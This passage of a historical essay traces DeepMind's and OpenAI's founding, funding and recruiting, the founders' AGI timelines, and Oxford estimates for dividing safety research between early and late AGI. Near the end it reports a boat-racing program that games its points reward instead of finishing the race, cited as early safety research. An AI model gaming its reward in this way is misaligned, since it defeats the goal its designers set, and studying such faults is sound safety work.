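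Hassabis remembers the plan in much the same way. In an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he recalled that the founders extrapolated computing power and algorithms and predicted AGI would take around 20 years. Founders' memories of their own foresight deserve some suspicion, but Legg's posts from the time support this one. (Legg has hardly moved since, to judge by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.)

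### Build first, then make it safe

Legg was also openly worried. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, and his last slide described what he supposed the early 2020s would be like. Desktop computers would perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well. Many groups would be working on AGI modeled on the brain. The most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than their desktops, but there would still be no practical theory of how to make the resulting AGI friendly.

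Wood (2009) wrote up the talk in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Given the progress he saw, he thought that responding by looking for reasons to think AGI would take longer was "a reckless course of action." His position is close to step 1 of the argument about AGI. He didn't claim that AGI would come by the early 2020s, only that people shouldn't count on it coming later.

Legg told Kruel in 2011 that he considered AI the number one risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and said that nobody had a good estimate. He thought the problem needed much more money, but warned that money alone might make things worse. He also feared that if companies and governments began to panic in secret, they might start an arms race.

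Even so, Legg didn't think safety could come first. People disagreed about what intelligence was and how to measure it, so he doubted they could make an AGI safe before they knew how it would work. He expected abstract analysis of the question to be very shaky. Karnofsky had made nearly the same complaint about the Singularity Institute, but he concluded that donors shouldn't fund it, while Legg concluded that somebody should get on with building AGI. In 2009 Legg had criticized the institute for betting on a single, highly constrained design. He preferred a parent organization that would back several AGI teams, drop the ones that stalled, and concentrate on making the leading design safe once it made serious progress.

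If useful safety work requires a rough design of AGI, then developing one is part of the preparation. But doing so also brings AGI closer, and Legg did not weigh the two effects against each other in his answer to Kruel.

### A minute with Peter Thiel

In the comments on *The Teenies*, Legg mentioned that he and a few colleagues were looking for funding, and that venture capitalists didn't seem like the right place to start. Venture funds usually have to pay their investors back in about ten years, so a founder who expects to still be far from his goal by then needs a very patient investor.

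Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal, looked like a possible investor. He funded the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to surpass human intelligence. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there, mainly to get a minute with Thiel. He spoke at the August 2010 summit about what AGI researchers could learn from neuroscience.

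Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is the fullest recent history of the company. By its account, as summarized in a *Book Review* on the blog Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Yudkowsky thus helped DeepMind find its first investor, although he wanted the theory of safe AI finished before anyone built the AI itself.

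Hassabis had been among the best young chess players in the world, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel asked him to come back the next day with his co-founders. According to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, Thiel later invested about $2.25 million. He had doubts about London because he thought nobody could build a big technology company outside Silicon Valley.

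Hodson reports that the first round raised £2 million, of which Thiel supplied £1.4 million, or roughly 70%. That matches the dollar figure for Thiel's share at about $1.60 to the pound, close to the exchange rate at the time.

Thiel doesn't seem to have invested out of fear of AGI. In a talk at the 2009 summit, he said he was most worried that the Singularity would take too long, since the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. He was also comfortable with DeepMind partly because so few people agreed with it, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's book, on LessWrong.

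### The other investors, and a refusal

Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, also invested. He told CNBC in June 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could become dangerous, rather than for the return. Jaan Tallinn, who was already supporting the Singularity Institute, invested too. His conversation with Karnofsky about hidden shutdown mechanisms suggests that safety probably mattered more to him than profit.

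Musk's reason for investing comes closest to the argument that a small chance of early AGI justifies urgent work. It can be worth watching a danger that will probably never arrive, and buying a small stake in a company is a cheap way to do it. But Musk didn't say how likely the danger was or when it might arrive.

By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more in DeepMind because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. A LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book understood the first reason but found the second bizarre for 2012.

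Hiring went better. Legg had noticed in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers because they feared other academics would call them cranks. He told TIME that he used to test people's reactions by bringing up how soon AGI might arrive and how risky it might be. Many found the subject "completely bonkers." He was looking for people comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art.

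DeepMind could offer such people a job working openly on what they had been keeping quiet about. It set up in the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from UCL, and recruited many researchers from Europe, where Google and Facebook were competing less hard for them. Hodson thinks that moving early to hire and keep the best people may have been the company's greatest accomplishment. This early hiring is also decent evidence for step 4, since a few million pounds would have achieved much less in a crowded field.

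### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, after competing with Facebook for it. Efrati reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) that Google was paying more than $500 million, and Hodson later put the price at $600 million.

Accounts differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and planned to pay for its research by designing games. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book describes a company running short of money, whose chief executive disliked fundraising and put science first. Both could be true, because DeepMind could have had enough cash for a games studio but not for a twenty-year research program. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports Mallaby's view that Hassabis already understood that whoever could afford to stay in the AI race would win it.

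Thiel and the other early investors made a return of 5,000%, by Hodson's figures. That would turn $2.25 million into about $115 million, roughly a fifth of the sale price, which is plausible for someone who supplied most of the first round. An investor who stands to make fifty times his money needs only a 2% chance of success to break even on average. Venture capitalists take such bets all the time, and they don't need any belief about the future of humanity to do so. This one paid off in a little over three years without any AGI, because Google wanted the company.

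The founders were making a different bet, on a long plan with poor odds, aimed at a technology they thought was probably coming. Legg thought there was about an even chance that somebody would build AGI by 2028, but the chance that it would be DeepMind's three founders, working in an attic, was surely far lower. They started in 2010 because the work would take about twenty years and, as Hassabis remembers it, almost nobody else was doing it. That reason would have held even if there had been no chance of AGI by 2020.

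The founders' worry about the stakes is clearest in the terms of the sale. Efrati reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. According to one of Hodson's anonymous sources, the two companies also signed a contract, drafted by senior London barristers, that gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the contract. If the source is right, the founders used part of their bargaining power to get a clause that would matter only if they succeeded in building AGI. The arrangement didn't reassure Musk, whose fear of what Google might do with DeepMind became one of the reasons for starting OpenAI.

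## OpenAI's founding, recruiting and money, 2015 to 2017

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was then running Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in very young startups, and he asked whether it should start a "Manhattan Project for AI." He thought they could get many of the top 50 or so researchers. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and that the staff get startup-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

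The public can read these emails because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. A jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS reported that he vowed to appeal. The verdict was only about the filing deadline, so it didn't settle what the founders had wanted. Lawyers on each side picked exhibits that helped their case, and OpenAI published others to defend itself. But the founders wrote the emails before they knew how OpenAI would turn out, which makes the emails better evidence than later interviews.

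Altman's email gave neither a date nor a probability for AGI, and his reasoning doesn't depend on either. If somebody is certain to build AGI eventually, and it matters a great deal who does it first, then it makes sense to start once a rival you distrust has started. Google had bought DeepMind 16 months earlier. The urgency in Altman's email comes from Google's head start, whereas in the five-step argument it comes from the chance that little time is left. Altman's reason for urgency would be about as strong if AGI were thirty years away, provided that head starts last that long.

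Altman had come closer to the five steps in a blog post that February. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everybody. He was ranking dangers by both severity and likelihood, as in an expected value calculation.

### The plan and the dinner

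In June Altman sent Musk a plan for the lab, and Musk agreed to all of it. The lab would "create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, which seemed to Altman the safest future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement." The lab would start with seven to ten people. A board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get YC shares on top of a salary, so that their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built.

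So the plan from the beginning was to build AGI first, rather than to prepare for somebody else's. (Whether the danger justified that is a separate question.)

The founders worried that it was too late to start a lab. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, recalled in a 2019 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Greg Brockman*, that they spent a whole dinner in July 2015 discussing this. The big companies had already hired many of the best researchers and would always have far more money. A lab also needs five to ten strong people at once, so two founders and a product wouldn't be enough. They concluded that starting one "wasn't obviously impossible," so it seemed worth trying.

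That is a very low bar, and it makes sense only if success would be worth a lot, but it applied to starting a lab. About AGI itself, Brockman said the founders had a general picture that it "might be possible sooner than people think," and that they should try to make it go well. This is close to step 1, but it is vague. Those people may have expected AGI in 2100 or never, so someone could expect it fifty years sooner than they did and still not expect it within ten years.

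Brockman also had a theory of what a new lab could change, which is what the argument most needs to explain. Two people invented the telephone on the same day, and if Einstein had never been born, someone else would have discovered relativity, perhaps 20 years later. Inventors can't make something that nobody else ever would, but they can set the conditions under which a technology is born, as the academics behind the internet did when they made it open to anyone. I find this fairly persuasive about inventions in general, but 20 years is a long time to someone who fears that AGI will come before anyone is ready, because a lab that brings it forward by that much takes away years that other people might have used to prepare.

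### What the founders told recruits

Musk made the plainest case for acting in a November 2015 email to Altman. He said he would give the lab as much time as was useful, even if that left less for SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat," he wrote, "then action should follow belief." The email appears in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a list of trial exhibits by Field, a reporter at The Verge. Musk claimed only that AI might soon destroy humanity, and he thought that possibility was enough to act on.

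The founders were more restrained in public. Musk thought the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and he drafted the opening himself on December 8. He warned readers that the outcome was uncertain and the pay low compared with what others would offer, but hoped the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field. OpenAI released the final version three days later. In the passage that AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) quotes, the founders still call the outcome uncertain, but they warn that "the work is difficult" rather than that the pay is low.

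They also wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. When it did, they wrote, the world would need a leading lab that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The founders didn't mention any chance of AGI within ten years, though they could have used one to explain the hurry.

By then the warning about pay was also going out of date. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI massive counteroffers. He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS," the field's main conference, and he wanted to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding team had accepted $175,000 each. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised that to $275,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore all counteroffers. They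 also got 0.25% of YC's stock. The standard offer for later hires was $175,000 plus a yearly bonus of $125,000, which could be more or nothing, depending on a performance review.

In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk figures for what other companies were paying or offering. The table compares four of them with OpenAI's terms, excluding the YC stock.

| Researcher | Elsewhere, per year | OpenAI, per year |
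|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 offered by DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after haggling | $275,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 at Google, of which $600,000 in stock | $275,000 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $300,000 with the standard bonus |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million offered by Facebook, but only verbally | $275,000 |

The YC stock narrows the gap. Brockman valued 0.12% of YC at $125,000, after discounting it steeply because nobody could sell the shares for about eight years. At that rate, a founding member's 0.25% was worth about $260,000.

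OpenAI's pay was low for some recruits and normal for others. Schulman gave up no pay by turning down DeepMind, while Zaremba gave up nearly $1 million a year in salary, assuming Facebook would have honored its offer. Brockman reported that Tulloch was very close to joining but concerned about such a large pay cut, and Brockman asked Musk whether to hold firm. Musk told him to raise the offer and do whatever it took, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind."

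The founders thought recruits gave up that much money because they wanted to do the right thing. On launch day, Altman told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying that DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman was a recruiter reporting to a donor, so he may have exaggerated a little. That afternoon, Musk wrote to the new team that their rivals outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin," but that they had right on their side and he liked the odds.

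Recruits also had more ordinary reasons to join. OpenAI planned to publish its research, which many scientists value, and they would be able to work with one another. Sutskever openly acknowledged that publishing helped with recruiting. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis emailed Musk that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might be "actually very dangerous." *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (techyes, 2026), a later copy of Field's list, names Hassabis as the sender. The email linked to a post by Scott Alexander, who had worried about a sudden jump in AI abilities. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps a reckless person with a lot of hardware build unsafe AI first.

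Sutskever, whom the founders had hired away from Google to direct the research, didn't dispute this. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, at least "for recruitment purposes." That strategy is safe only if AGI is not about to arrive and the lab can tell when it is getting close. Someone who gave AGI a 1% chance within a few years might accept the risk in return for better staff, but according to the five-step argument, people should take that sort of chance seriously.

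### A billion dollars

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In November 2015 Musk told them they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The founders then announced that nine backers, including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Amazon's cloud business, had together committed $1 billion. They said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

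According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Together, that is roughly 14% of the billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk several times at the trial whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion. Musk said that he had also contributed his ideas and his reputation. After the judge told him to answer, he said that he gave $38 million "in strict monetary terms." In 2023 he had put the figure at $100 million.

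OpenAI's working budget was always far smaller than the funding it had announced. In February 2016 Altman told Musk they would need more money than planned, because of salaries and how fast Musk wanted to grow. Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, Altman $10 million a year, and other donors $5 million a year, according to techyes. By August 2017 Musk had given $15.4 million for 2016 and $16 million for 2017. He then held back his next quarterly payment during a quarrel over who would control the lab. Microsoft offered $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million, and that $50 million discount was more than all the cash Musk ever gave.

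Musk felt that the other donors had let him down. According to Brockman's notes on a November 2017 conversation, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that he had expected to be one donor among several but had ended up supplying 70% of the cash, and that there were "all these names on the website" who hadn't contributed. His percentage is about right. OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 and 2017 list revenue of about $46 million, and Musk's $31.4 million would be 68% of that, though the comparison is rough because some of his money went through another charity first.

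According to Brockman's notes from the same day, Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, had pointed out that Musk wasn't going to risk his personal fortune or give up on Mars. If he really thought AGI would happen first and change everything, the notes continue, "then why not?"

The question is fair, because by the reasoning in the five steps, even a 1% chance of early AGI can justify enormous sums, and Musk had much more to give. He could answer that he no longer trusted the people running the lab. The argument justifies only work that improves the outcome, so a donor who doubts that his money will do so can stop giving while still believing that AGI is near and dangerous. Even in October 2015, when Altman asked him for money, Musk wanted to settle governance before giving any, because he didn't want to fund something that turned out to go in the wrong direction.

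He may also have thought the lab needed so much money that giving part of it was pointless. Brockman and Sutskever had concluded by 2017 that they would eventually need about $10 billion, and Musk told them that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the number. The calculation in the first section of the argument assumes that every dollar buys a little safety. If a lab needs $10 billion to matter at all, the first $100 million buys very little unless the rest follows.

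### The odds they gave

Musk estimated the chance of early AGI in an email to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman on February 19, 2016. He wrote that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He said it might not pass 50% within two to three years but would likely pass 10%, which didn't sound crazy to him given DeepMind's resources. OpenAI (2024) published the email with Sutskever's reply.

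Musk didn't define a deep mind, but if he meant AGI, this is a very short timeline. A 10% chance in every three-year period adds up to about 30% over ten years. Musk's estimate is close to the 10% chance by 2018 that Shane Legg gave in 2011, though Legg was counting AGI from any source and Musk only from one company. Someone who believed Musk's figure wouldn't need to argue from a 1% chance.

But Musk may not quite have believed it himself. In the next paragraph he wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." That is a sensible rule for a company that complacency could ruin, but if the resulting number goes into an expected value calculation, the stakes count twice. Musk would have raised the probability because the stakes were high, and the calculation would then multiply it by those same stakes. If his real estimate was 2% and he raised it to 10% to be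 safe, the calculation would justify five times as much effort as his own beliefs supported.

Sutskever replied the same morning and was much less excited. Musk had suggested that AI mainly needed to master concepts, and that linking many neural networks together might do it. Sutskever listed other unsolved problems:

- learning from data that nobody has labeled,
- applying what a system learned in one task to another,
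- continuing to learn throughout its life.

He also said AI was "doing pretty badly with language right now." He thought they couldn't build AI yet because they lacked key ideas, and that computers might also be too slow, though nobody could tell. In his view, powerful ideas came from top people, and big computer clusters were well worth having but mattered less. He gave no probability. If he was right about ideas, OpenAI could best make progress by hiring a few exceptional researchers before someone else did, which fits how it was spending its money.

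Seventeen months later, in July 2017, he had changed his mind about computers. He wrote to Musk and Brockman that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. He argued that past breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of experiments that run longer, and that faster hardware would therefore make more possible. He expected hardware for AI to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in total.

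Sutskever thought that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment could use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm." Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments. That puts AGI six to eight years away at the earliest, between 2023 and 2025. He thought several key ideas were missing, such as how to make a system curious or able to find the deep causes of things. But he expected people to discover them once they had the hardware, as physicists would with a big enough particle accelerator.

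This is the best example in the emails of the timeline that the five-step argument requires. Sutskever treated AGI within ten years as a serious possibility but did not predict it. He concluded that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, for about $12 million plus running costs, and keep increasing its spending exponentially. He guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. He was asking for money, which gave him a reason to make AGI sound close.

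He also made forecasts that are easier to check. Within three years, he wrote, robotics should be completely solved, AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and convincing chatbots should exist. The first three hadn't happened by July 2020, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. In the same letter he promised a complete solution by the end of August to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool an AI, but nobody found one. In June he had promised that OpenAI would solve one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2 within a month, and its program beat the world's best players within two months.

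Sutskever's predictions were usually too early, sometimes by years. In December 2025, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* that the company had an AI that did better than most of its smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. Someone who knew Sutskever's record in 2017 should have moved his dates later, but it would have been hard to move them so much later that the chance of AGI within ten years fell below 1%.

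### The small chances

Several of the founders' remarks about small chances concern OpenAI's prospects against Google rather than the arrival of AGI. On February 1, 2018, Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, which he thought was the only way to have any hope of competing with Google. Even then, he wrote, the chance of being a counterweight was small, but "It just isn't zero." That December he told the others that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He added that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that they needed billions every year, starting immediately, or should forget it.

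Musk evidently thought a small chance was importantly different from none, since he wanted to go ahead when he gave Tesla a small chance but told OpenAI to change or give up when he gave it none. People reason this way when the prize is very large. The argument about AGI follows the same pattern, though Musk was applying it to winning a race. His 1% is the only figure near 0.1 to 1% in these emails, and no first-hand statement by an OpenAI founder that early AGI had a 0.1 to 1% chance has turned up.

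Altman's recollection that the work was worth doing even with a small chance of success is also about the lab. He wrote in *Ten years* that OpenAI had come from "a deeply uncertain start" and that it now looked like they had a shot at their mission. Since he claimed only a shot even after ChatGPT and GPT-4, he may have thought the odds in 2015 were very poor. But successful founders like to recall long odds, and he also remembered that everyone in the early photographs looked "unreasonably optimistic." Nobody put a number on OpenAI's chances in the 2015 emails.

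OpenAI might have been worth starting even with very poor odds of success if it could influence how others built AGI, but not if it mainly made Google hurry. The founders did not analyze either possibility in the emails. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had since moved to Tesla, raised a concern similar to the second in January 2018. He wrote to Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete and kept publishing, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy its advances and run them at scale.

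### Other reasons for starting

The founders wrote far more about Google than about timelines. Musk wanted to call the lab Freemind to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach." He told Brockman in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress." He later told Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, hadn't taken AI safety seriously enough when the two talked late into the night at Page's house.

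The fear that one company would rule the world with AGI is part of the argument about early AGI, because it supplies a large part of the stakes. People with this fear have more reason to act on a 10% chance that the company succeeds than people who only expect better software. But if the danger is mostly that Google builds AGI first, a safety institute with no AGI project would do little about it, and a rival lab looks like the natural response. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could agree to build one without agreeing on when AGI would arrive.

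Brockman and Sutskever, at least, seem to have believed in the mission. In their 2019 post *The OpenAI Mission*, Sutskever wrote that he had come to think AGI might be built on a timescale relevant to his lifetime, and that he wanted to maximize its benefits and minimize its harms. Brockman called making AGI go well the most important problem he could imagine contributing to. They admitted that their predictions could be wrong in many ways, but justified the mission by its stakes, saying it would be critical if the predictions turned out to be right. But a lifetime is a much longer horizon than ten years, and people who expected AGI in the 2050s could have agreed with the post.

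The quarrel of 2017 shows the part played by ambition and money most clearly. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all agreed that the lab needed a for-profit company to raise enough for computers. Musk wanted between 50 and 60% of the shares, the chief executive post and initial control of the board. On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, whether by Hassabis or anyone else. They asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

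They criticized themselves just as harshly, admitting that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions and had neglected the question of who would control AGI because thinking about it seemed so hubristic. "We have not been seriously considering the implications of success," they wrote, and they compared this to the attitude of AI experts who don't worry about safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

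This admission counts against the idea that the small-chance argument drove OpenAI's founding, or at least that the founders followed it carefully. The argument depends entirely on what happens if AGI does arrive early. People who accept it should spend much of their time thinking about that case, but Brockman and Sutskever, two of the people best placed to do so, found after nearly two years that they hadn't. The founders had done some of this work. In 2015 Altman had proposed a safety board to act as a "second key" before OpenAI released anything dangerous, and bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might threaten humanity. When Brockman and Sutskever did think about success, they said what they thought, even though they risked losing both Musk and Altman.

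Musk replied within ten minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Two days later Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep the nonprofit and thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations if they made a real effort. Altman was sure only of tens of millions. He said Holden Karnofsky, whose organization Open Philanthropy had already made OpenAI a grant that year, might give much more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman floated a figure of $100 million, but Karnofsky hadn't firmly committed to anything.

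## Why an unlikely early date might deserve more effort than its odds suggest

When Open Philanthropy agreed to fund OpenAI in March 2017, it was partly preparing for the possibility that AGI would arrive sooner than it expected. A researcher at Oxford had worked out the reasoning two years earlier. If AGI comes early, few people will have prepared for it, so each person's work will matter more than if it takes fifty years and thousands of others have time to join in. Someone who accepts this can think the possibility of early AGI justifies working on it now, even if they don't think early AGI is likely.

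This sharpens step 4 of the five-step argument, because the shortage of people is worst for the earliest dates.

### One more researcher

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute assumed that AI safety research is worth doing and asked how much of it should prepare for AGI arriving soon.

His argument starts from how little anyone knows about the problem's difficulty. Suppose that making AGI safe takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years, and that the true figure has a 25% chance of falling in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. A field that puts in 100 researcher-years then has a 25% chance of finishing, and one that puts in 10,000 has a 75% chance. One more researcher-year adds about 0.1 percentage points to the first field's chance and about 0.001 to the second's.

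So the value of an extra researcher is inversely proportional to the number already at work. We can compare two dates by dividing the probability of each by the number of people who will have worked on it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Chance | Researchers | Chance ÷ researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within ten years | 1% | 100 | 0.0001 |
| AGI within ten years, lower estimate | 0.1% | 100 | 0.00001 |
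| AGI later | 60% | 10,000 | 0.00006 |

If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving early and a 60% chance of arriving later, extra work on the early case is worth more, because that case has a hundredth as many researchers. If the early chance is only 0.1%, extra work on the later case is worth six times as much. The two are worth the same when the early chance is 0.6%.

The earlier calculation of lives saved compared safety research with guardrails, and its conclusion was the same whether the chance of early AGI was 1% or 0.1%. A safety researcher choosing a project has to compare it with other safety research, and then the difference between 1% and 0.1% can determine which project to choose, though nobody forecasts AGI well enough to tell 0.5% from 0.7%.

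The advantage also shrinks each time somebody acts on the argument. Even at 1%, the early case stops being the better choice once 67 more people have joined the first hundred, so in this example the argument justifies moving a few dozen people.

If returns diminish in this way, the best division of all the work anyone ever does gives each case a share in proportion to its probability, which here means one researcher in 61 for the early case. But the early case deserves a larger share of *today's* effort, because people who join the field in 2040 will be too late to help with it.

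The argument depends on how quickly the returns from adding researchers diminish, and Cotton-Barratt warned that his assumption about returns was "doing quite a bit of work." If the chance of success grew with the square root of the number of researchers, the early scenario would need a 6% probability for work on it to break even. If each researcher added the same amount to that chance, it would need 60%.

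### The Oxford estimates

Cotton-Barratt counted the next two decades as "soon" and the five decades after that as "later." Besides probability and resources, his formula accounts for how well people today can tell what work will be useful. They can probably judge this better for an AGI fifteen years away than for one fifty years away. He asked colleagues at the institute for estimates, and got eight estimates of the first ratio in the table and five of each of the others.

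| Ratio | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI soon ÷ chance of AGI later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work if AGI comes soon ÷ if it comes later | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| All resources the later case will get ÷ all the early case will get | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done on the later case ÷ on the early case | 1 to 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a little extra work on the early case is worth about three times as much as the same work on the later one. But his colleagues' estimates varied so widely that the product ranges from 0.12 with the lowest estimates to 153 with the highest.

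This first model leaves out the people today's work attracts. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that each field grows exponentially, so someone who makes a field 1% larger now keeps it 1% larger permanently. An extra 1% is worth the same whether AGI comes in ten years or fifty, so the early case no longer gains from the shortage of time, only from having had less work so far. The medians then give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early case.

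He designed the two models to err in different directions and thought the truth lay between them. He was fairly sure that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude. He concluded more tentatively that people should do more about the early case.

His result doesn't hold if the chance of AGI soon is only 1%. A ratio of 0.22 would fit, for example, a 13% chance of AGI soon and a 60% chance later. With 1% instead of 13%, the first model gives 0.25, which favors the later case by four to one. The next table shows how likely AGI soon would have to be for the early case to equal the later one, if the chance of AGI later is 60% and today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to the early case.

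| Resources for the later case, per unit for the early case | Break-even chance of AGI soon |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 30 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

The break-even probability in the invented example was below 1% only because the later case had a hundred times as many researchers. None of the five people who estimated this ratio for Cotton-Barratt put it above 30.

Cotton-Barratt used a 1% chance of AGI soon to explain why people might neglect that possibility. If 1% is a sensible estimate today, AGI will fail to arrive soon 99 times in 100, and in most of those cases people will look back and think the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look wasted afterwards. People also like problems to be close and concrete, which would draw them toward the early case, but he guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger.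 He also saw some danger in overdoing the early work, because a field that seems confident of an early date may find it harder to get attention once the date has passed.

### Preparing for systems nobody has built

The blogger Jeff Kaufman spent most of July 2017 trying to decide how seriously to take the risk from advanced AI. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017), he wrote that most machine-learning researchers seemed to think AGI was too far off for anyone to know what it would be like or to make progress on its safety now. If they were right, the field's small size would not make safety work more valuable, because the work would have no relevance to AGI.

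In November 2016, Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, argued that people might build AGI by extending existing methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AGI and gave it a better than 10% chance. If AGI came this way, researchers already knew roughly what kind of system they had to make safe. He also thought AGI was much more likely to be prosaic if it came soon, so research on current methods suits the early case best.

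The loss from starting before the details are known is also limited. Suppose AGI could take several forms, each needing completely different safety work, and the most likely form has a one in four chance. A researcher who prepares for that form wastes the effort three times out of four. Waiting until the form is clear would make each hour of work at most four times as productive, but it may leave few hours for the work.

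Christiano guessed that an hour of safety work was perhaps ten times as important if AGI came within 15 years as if it came later, mainly because of diminishing returns. With that weight, a 1% chance of early AGI counts as much as a 10% chance of later AGI, which is still much less than a 60% chance of later AGI.

In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei said early safety work was a good bet even if it turned out to have nothing to do with AGI. He worked on faults in ordinary machine learning that could become dangerous in more powerful systems. For example, OpenAI had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program circled in a lagoon collecting targets instead of finishing the race. Amodei said the head start would be very valuable if research on such problems proved relevant to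 AGI. Otherwise, he would just have done some other kind of machine learning, and people would work on safety later.

That summer Amodei, Christiano and colleagues, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, published a way to train a program when nobody can write down the goal. A person watches two short clips of the program's behavior and picks the better one, and a second program learns to predict those choices and supplies the reward. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip after a person spent about half an hour choosing between clips. OpenAI later used a descendant of this method to train ChatGPT, so at least one piece of early safety work was aimed at the right kind of system. Amodei risked little on his bet because he would have been doing machine learning anyway, but a funder or someone who changes careers for this risks more.

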